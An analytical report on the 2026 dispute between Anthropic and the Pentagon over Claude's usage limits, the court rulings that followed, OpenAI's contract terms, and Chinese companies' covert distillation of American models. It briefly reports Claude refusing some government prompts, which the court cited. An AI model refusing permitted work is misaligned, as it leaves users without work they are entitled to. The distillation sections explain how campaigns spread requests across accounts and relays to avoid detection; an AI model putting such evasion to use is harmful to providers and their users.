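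Anthropic therefore can't enforce its military policy by technical means, and probably wouldn't know if the Pentagon broke it. Its evidence in the Chinese cases came largely from activity it could see on its own service. It couldn't write a similar report about Claude Gov, so the lack of published American cases isn't evidence that the US government has shown restraint.

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put frontier AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The companies were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some were still settling the details. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese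 academic commentary, notes that the department wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. By September, the department had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

### Operations and hacking

The Pentagon has used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, three appeals judges wrote in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The raid of 3 January 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, matters most to the later dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor,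 about its technology's role in the raid. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. It is unclear from these accounts whether Claude did something like help choose the route or only summarised documents.

Fox News reported that the US military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could include older image-recognition software as well as frontier models. Leaving the final decisions to humans also does not guarantee careful review, as the operators in GTG-1002 made the final decisions too, sometimes after two minutes.

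Even less is public about American hacking. Anthropic's policy allowed offensive operations, and Amodei said that agencies used Claude for "cyber operations", which could mean attack, defence or both. News reports in the court record indicate that the NSA began deploying Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic had announced the model for defensive work, but the NSA also spies on foreign networks, and a newly found software flaw is useful for either purpose. American agencies with permission and a capable model have probably tried using it for attack. But no public account gives the targets, methods and results of an American operation, as Anthropic's did for GTG-1002.

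China's government has not supplied one either. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers in the September 2026 article but described no attack on China with either model. He warned that "some countries and organizations" could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into a path of attack and carry out complex hacking tasks. His list of six risks also included AI's effect on military operations.

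Martin points out that Western governments had said much the same. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could change hacking and defence within months. Reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion.

Chen cited no actual attacks, which is weak evidence that his ministry had not caught American agencies using these models. The ministry had published a detailed accusation against the NSA over the national time centre, so it might have publicised such a case too. However, victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the ministry might prefer to keep a detection secret. Chen was also arguing against American technology controls, which gave him reason to stress the danger even without a case to cite.

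### The two limits Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

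Amodei used the term "mass domestic surveillance" to cover more than illegal wiretapping. American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A model can combine records that may each reveal little into a full picture of anyone's life, and do this for millions of people. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

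Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei did not reject them in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current models were not reliable enough and that proper safeguards did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it did not accept.

A developer is clearly qualified to judge whether its product is reliable enough for a weapon. It has no special expertise in how much surveillance a country should permit, although its engineers may understand better than legislators what the technology makes possible. The Pentagon's objection to a private veto is therefore stronger for the surveillance limit than for the weapons limit, which commanders have practical reasons to want.

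Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by an Anthropic executive who attended, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while the other treated Claude as essential to it.

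President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its invoices.

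The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, sent the company new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". He had signed the memo justifying the designation two days earlier.

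The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. That period ended in early September, but Vincent reported that on 11 September the department was still preparing to move the last of its classified work to other models by October. By contrast, White House officials were already discussing collaboration on Mythos with Amodei by mid-April.

### OpenAI's agreement

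OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and making high-stakes automated decisions, as in "social credit" systems. The first two are much the same as Anthropic's limits. But the contract permits use "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions.

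The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing, senior review and appropriate human judgement, but it does not ban such weapons. The clause therefore does not forbid a weapon from acting alone where the law and the department's policy allow it.

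OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change could not loosen the limits. It also says that its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send instructions to a weapon by radio, as long as nobody jammed the link.

The surveillance clause originally ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. This addressed Amodei's main example. Because the text uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it is not entirely clear whether the ban covers data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence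 agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs the models with its own safety systems, can update its classifiers, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It might therefore be able to detect and stop a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic had only a promise. OpenAI's claim that its guardrails are better than Anthropic's is plausible for enforcement but less so for the wording of the weapons limit. Outsiders can't verify the claim because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract.

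Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, and later apologised for his tone. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the terms to every developer, and it opposed the designation.

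### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older one, section 3252 of the laws governing the military, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for example to stop it from working.

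Lin decided the case under the older law on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and had no reasonable basis for the designation. The Pentagon's entire rationale was Michael's four-page memo, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government had since backed away from the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

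Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government had threatened to compel Anthropic to work for it, kept negotiating after the designation, and then sought the company's help with Mythos. She did not dispute that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

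The two courts also disagreed about how much it matters that Anthropic can't access its models once they are deployed. Lin treated this as nearly decisive. Katsas replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. He is right that a supplier can influence a product without a kill switch. But that is true of every developer, and especially of OpenAI, which can update its safety systems while the Pentagon is using them.

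The refusals Katsas mentioned are also weak evidence of risk, at least in the one case Lin described. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the definition, and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, which would not cover an honest company that openly enforces its contract. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label, Bot Mutiny reported.

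The rulings do not directly contradict each other, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems. Lin ruled that the wider ban, on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business, was illegal. After her ruling, Michael stressed that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

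On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and the court may not want to second-guess the Pentagon during a conflict.

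### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability for war. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. He argues that a company may refuse the military's business but cannot expect to become part of its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

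The argument also has a practical side, because an officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether the software will do the job and whether the contract allows it. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That would be a bad arrangement in a crisis, even if the company answered quickly and always agreed. A Lawfare analysis found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

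Anthropic disputes that it ever wanted a role in operational decisions. It says that its limits cover broad kinds of use, that it has never objected to a particular operation, and that to its knowledge neither limit had hindered the military's use of its models. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's role in the operation that caused the dispute. He also offered to help move the department to another supplier if it preferred one.

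Anthropic's best argument is that the government did much more than change suppliers. If the Pentagon dislikes a developer's contract terms, it can buy from one of the developers that accept the Pentagon's terms. Calling the company a security threat and threatening its unrelated business is a way to make other developers afraid to ask for any limits. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Retired senior officers had backed the company earlier, and so had employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities.

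The Pentagon can reasonably decline to buy Claude, but it has a poor case for calling Anthropic a saboteur. Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed at the May hearing that models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They are right, but unpredictability is also one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping its models out of autonomous weapons.

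### Does the customer justify the difference?

The table compares tasks that appear in the Chinese cases with the rules for American government use.

| Task | Chinese case of misuse | Rule or practice for the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks on air defences | GTG-17002 | Amodei listed operational planning among existing uses |
| Breaking into foreign networks | GTG-1002 | Anthropic's military policy allowed offensive cyber operations |
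| Studying foreign weapons | GTG-17003 | The same policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence |
| Tracking the country's own citizens | GTG-14021 | Anthropic banned mass surveillance; OpenAI's contract bans deliberate surveillance |

The last row is the only one where the developers' rules treat the two governments at all alike. The government's identity also matters least there, because choosing petitioners for the police to intercept is wrong whoever does it. Software for planning attacks on radars and missile batteries, by contrast, is ordinary military work that any large air force would want. Anthropic therefore needs a reason other than the task itself to refuse it to a Chinese institute and allow it to the Pentagon. Developers and officials give four overlapping reasons.

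The reason given in the contracts is legality. The Pentagon may use the models for lawful purposes, and American law restricts how it fights and whom it spies on. But each government writes its own laws, and the researcher in GTG-17002 was probably acting lawfully in China. Amodei thinks American law permits surveillance that it shouldn't. Legality is a more useful distinction when independent judges can enforce the law, as Lin did against the president and the defense secretary. A Chinese company could hardly expect to win such a case against the PLA. But judges can't review a classified operation they never hear about, and the appeals court was reluctant to interfere in a military decision.

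Democratic oversight is a stronger reason, because it lets people correct a government that misuses its power. The American press reported the dispute within weeks, and Congress could write either of Anthropic's limits into law. In GTG-14021, by contrast, the police used Claude against the people who might have complained about them. Oversight protects Americans much better than it protects foreigners, though. People in Venezuela and Iran cannot vote in the United States, and Anthropic's surveillance limit covers only Americans. Oversight also depends on information. When Hegseth notified congressional committees of the designation, he did not explain in his letters what milder measures the Pentagon had considered, although the law requires the Pentagon to find that none was reasonably available.

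The most candid reason for treating the two countries' use differently is alliance with the United States. Amodei wants AI to help democracies "defeat our autocratic adversaries", and OpenAI says that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting them. This explains why targeting software is welcome when the United States uses it but not when China does. The reasoning will persuade people who already want the United States to prevail, including Taiwanese who live near the targets in GTG-17002. A Chinese developer could use the same reasoning to justify serving the PLA. It also sets no limit on what an ally may do, so Anthropic needed separate rules for that.

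The argument from ownership is that a developer may choose its customers, which requires no judgement about either government. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, the researcher in GTG-17002 had no right to use Claude, whatever the software was for. But the same right lets a developer refuse the Pentagon, and Hegseth was prepared to override it with the Defense Production Act. Had he done so, Anthropic would have had little more say over its own government's use of Claude than a Chinese developer could expect over Beijing's use of its models.

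## Distillation of American models by Chinese companies

A Chinese agency that can't get a Claude account may still be able to use a Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude. Two days earlier, the US government had accused six companies of distilling American models. Five companies were on both lists.

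### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It first collects prompts, such as 100,000 faulty programs, each with a description of what goes wrong. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the responses. Then it filters the responses, for instance by running each repaired program and discarding those that still fail. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the remaining responses. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

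Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, fine-tuning raises the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, having seen everything before it. In the original method, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student also learned how likely the teacher had considered the other possible tokens. Commercial services don't reveal enough for that. What companies do today is closer to generating synthetic training data, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

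Reasoning traces are more useful than answers because they give the student more to imitate. If the teacher's output gives only the fault's location, line 212, the student has to learn to get from thousands of lines of code to one number in a single step. A trace breaks this into small steps, including discarded guesses, and each step is much easier to predict from the one before. The student can then use the same method on other programs. Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that data without the traces would be very hard to train on. American developers therefore hide or summarise their models' traces, and Chinese companies have worked hard to recover them.

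A teacher model can also help without providing text to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes companies using American models to clean their training data and grade their own models' work. Grading is part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good solutions. The student model has to make these attempts itself, but a stronger model can grade them.

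According to Anthropic, Z.ai used two American models as teachers in its work on hacking before the release of its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers turned public data on software flaws into a set of challenges and had another American developer's best model solve them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek's R1 was used to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen, a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. A student with only 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9%. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, R1 scored 71.5%, the larger student 62.1% and the smaller one 33.8%. The smaller student apparently had enough capacity to learn how to do the mathematics but not to learn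 much of the science.

### Ordinary distillation, broken terms and covert campaigns

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster Flash versions, and OpenAI offers customers tools for making smaller models of their own. American labs also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia describes this as legal. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot had trained on Claude, some of what Inkling learned may have originally come from Claude.

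American developers' terms of service forbid using their closed models to train a competitor. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called this a contractual violation in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She added that recreating a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Lambert recalls that academics and small American developers used to worry about these terms, but says no small developer has faced action.

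Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission. These campaigns usually depend on fraud, such as opening accounts under false identities, paying with stolen cards, or using other people's API keys. The fraud would be wrong even if the company using the accounts never trained a model, and it is a firmer basis for the word "theft" than the copying is. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI researchers objected to American officials' talk of stolen intellectual property, arguing that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. American developers are themselves being sued by authors and artists who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

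CNAS adds nationality to its definition, reserving the term "adversarial distillation" for work that benefits a foreign adversary or companies under an adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that used the same stolen cards to copy the same model would not qualify. The definition is useful for drafting national-security rules, but it rests on the assumption that what benefits a Chinese company also benefits the Chinese state.

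### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic first published figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's response, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million more, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

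The September figures were much larger. The daily averages in the table are totals divided by the number of days, with "between May and July" counted as all 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
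| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day over the periods Anthropic counted. DeepSeek's figure was about 80 times the one from February. Its use may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have got better at recognising it, and it isn't possible to tell which from the figures alone.

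Not every exchange becomes a training example. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean material it had already extracted, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to answer customers. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems and research new model designs, which could speed up Qwen's development without adding to its training data.

Lambert estimates that the first 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But according to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Beyond some point, more answers of the same kind probably add little, so Alibaba is unlikely to have gained close to 12 times as much as MiniMax did from its 13 million exchanges.

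In other respects the figures are too low. They cover only the campaigns that one developer detected against its own models, and they leave out second-hand material. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from services that passed on users' requests to Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect the conversations, since a Chinese AI company would otherwise have little reason to exclude its own models.

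### What the account numbers mean for detection

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day through just over 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer's agent can also make hundreds of requests a day, because each step is a separate request. One such account might therefore not attract attention, but thousands of them working on similar tasks would be easy to notice.

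Moonshot was far less conspicuous when it passed its customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of under six a day each, though some accounts were probably busier. Many ordinary customers use a chatbot more than that, so a limit low enough to catch these accounts would also catch a large share of Claude's paying customers.

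Alibaba would have needed more than 500,000 accounts to spread its peak traffic as thinly as Moonshot did. Bulk extraction is therefore hard to hide just by using more accounts, whereas a company that relays a modest amount of customer traffic can keep the volume on each account low. The content of relayed requests is also less revealing, because Moonshot's customers asked about their own work in their own words, while Alibaba added the same instruction to every request.

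To find the quieter kind of campaign, a developer has to look for connections between accounts, such as similar payment details, registration dates or network routes. Even then, it may see only part of the campaign. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that, according to the US agencies, Chinese companies deliberately spread requests across providers and platforms so that no single one would detect them. CNAS points out that a cloud company may see the requests that Anthropic misses but may have promised its customers not to share them.

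### Kimi and DeepSeek users who got Claude

Moonshot forwarded some of its Kimi customers' requests to Claude, mostly to Opus, and showed them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. It also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. DeepSeek did much the same to selected customers who used its models through programming tools such as Claude Code, according to Anthropic.

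The practice gave the companies realistic prompts as well as answers. Lambert says finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building a training set, and customers with real problems supply them for free. Relaying may also have saved the companies some of their scarce computing power, although Anthropic doesn't give this as a motive.

Xiaomi collected prompts from users of its own MiMo models, without deceiving them about which model was answering, and later replayed their saved sessions through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a new model free, and then extended the offer, to attract developers whose sessions it could use. Most of the replaying began as the free period was ending.

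Anthropic assessed that one Moonshot customer was probably affiliated with the PLA. The customer uploaded surveillance footage of one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities and institutes belonging to a state defence-electronics group. A police unit or a contractor might also have such footage, and Anthropic does not explain what else linked the customer to the PLA.

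The customers whose requests DeepSeek relayed included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. Their tool used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another customer was an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. The operator's requests exposed working passwords for a government database.

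If Anthropic's assessment is right, its computers processed the footage and Claude presumably answered, so Anthropic may have served the PLA without knowing it. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude answered, so the response may have been a refusal or of no use. Anthropic could read the prompt, but it had no agreement with this user and did not know that the request came from one of Moonshot's customers. In its work for the Pentagon, by contrast, it knew who the customer was but could not read the prompts.

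Anthropic did not knowingly work for the PLA, but it is still responsible for what Claude did. A request to judge one person's behaviour from a camera archive looks like surveillance no matter who sends it. Anthropic could have blocked the request based on its content alone, but does not mention doing so in its account.

The user didn't gain much of a capability either. A user who doesn't know that Claude is answering can't make plans that depend on it, and Moonshot could switch back to Kimi at any moment. Footage from outside Chinese military sites went to an American company in return for an answer that Kimi might have given nearly as well. Moonshot and DeepSeek exposed Chinese police and state companies in the same way.

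The relays also complicate attribution, because a Chinese official's request can reach Claude without the official having chosen it. Some of the offices that seemed to prefer American models for routine work may have thought they were using Chinese ones. Relaying can't explain GTG-14021, in which a security bureau included Claude in its manual. But the hackers whose open directory was found in Hong Kong had both Claude Code and DeepSeek on their servers, and DeepSeek sometimes relayed requests made with that combination. If they used DeepSeek's own service, some of their "DeepSeek" answers may have come from Claude.

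### How far the Chinese state is involved

The US government made its first formal accusation in a memo of 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, attributed industrial-scale campaigns to "foreign entities, principally based in China", without directly blaming Beijing. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

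On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They gave no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the extraction, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also distinguished awareness from direction.

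That Chinese officials were aware of the distillation is a weak claim. OpenAI had publicly complained about distillation since early 2025, and Anthropic named three companies in February 2026. Chinese officials must have known of the allegations by then, and there is no public sign that they stopped the companies. The claim would be more significant if it covered the first campaigns in late 2024, but outsiders can't tell what the agencies know about that period. Tolerating a domestic company's breach of a foreign company's terms is also very different from ordering it.

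There are some signs of a closer link. CNAS thinks the three companies in Anthropic's February report used such similar methods that their efforts may have been coordinated. But rivals that buy from the same resellers, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did, would use similar methods even without coordination. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found published Chinese research on distillation, much of it by researchers affiliated with the PLA, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and some of it about avoiding detection. State institutions clearly want the technique, but the research doesn't connect them to the accounts that Moonshot or Alibaba used.

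The relays are evidence against close state control. A government running these campaigns would hardly have let DeepSeek send a police system's data to an American company, or let Moonshot do the same with passwords from major Chinese firms. Commercial competition explains this behaviour much better. On the public evidence, the companies were acting for themselves, and the government at most allowed it.

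China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The Next Web reported that in September the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. The embassy's statements do not address the accounts or the volumes. Neither side disputes the technique itself, and the American agencies also call distillation a valid training method.

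Critics have also questioned Washington's motives. A commentary from Fudan University describes the April memo as an effort to keep the competitive order aligned with American interests. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggests that approaching talks with China on AI security explain the advisory's timing. Both may be right about the politics, but the number of accounts Anthropic reported is still fairly specific evidence of distillation, even though outsiders can't check it.

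### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

The most specific American accusation, and one of the most doubtful, concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July, a week after the model's release, Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. According to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and researchers disagreed about whether the timing made distillation possible.

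Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS" and deserved a Guinness World Record. Lambert also thinks that Fable probably had no effect as a teacher for K3, because of the dates.

As Xian's joke implies, Moonshot could not have built K3 mainly from Fable, because a model of K3's size takes far longer than two weeks to train. Fable could still have played a smaller role, since a company can fine-tune a nearly finished model on new data in days. But Moonshot would have had little time to collect Fable's answers, filter them and check that they improved K3.

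The September advisory repeated the charge more firmly. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said Moonshot had extracted data from Fable 5 to train K3 and from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled a total of 18 American models for K3 and Kimi K2.

Anthropic's own account, published two days later, did not support the Fable claim. It said that the campaigns it had attributed to particular companies targeted its Opus-class models, and that most of the requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day period went to Opus. The only company it described as trying to distil Fable was Z.ai, which wanted the model's hacking abilities. Z.ai gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another developer's model.

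This isn't a denial, and the agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, from inside Moonshot or from a cloud company. But Anthropic had good reason to report any copying of its best model that it found, and it was willing to accuse Moonshot of much else. Anthropic's evidence that Moonshot trained on Opus is much stronger than anything officials have published about Fable.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

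The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also criticized DeepSeek's well-known claim that it trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

Their list of models weakens that argument. Most of the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for V3 and R1, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did not exist when V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so they could have helped only later versions. Some of the GPT-4 variants on the list were old enough to have contributed to the original V3, but nobody has published how much data DeepSeek took from them or what it would have cost.

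The April memo said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Kratsios added that foreign companies were building on "fragile foundations". If the memo is right, distillation makes Chinese models look better than they are and threatens America's lead less than the September advisory implied. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the memo's claim had been true a few months earlier but was not always true now, citing the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A distilled model that outperforms the original at something must have learned part of it elsewhere, so this example is a reason to doubt both that distilled models are always inferior and that distillation explains most of their quality.

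CNAS makes the best case that distillation matters a great deal. Well-funded, technically skilled companies in a very competitive market kept paying for access, replacing banned accounts and moving quickly to each new model, so they presumably found distillation useful. MiniMax, for example, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. China also has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data, so its labs have more need of a substitute. The quantities are also large by the standards of fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that R1's whole fine-tuning set was 6.4 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Lambert thinks the three companies took from Claude.

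This shows that distillation was worth its low price. A company that would otherwise have to hire experts or buy smuggled chips might well distil even for a modest improvement. Epoch AI estimates that distillation probably lets a company reach the same broad abilities with several times less computing power, and that the saving is larger for narrow abilities. It doubts that this makes up for a rival having ten times the computing power, and calls its own evidence patchy.

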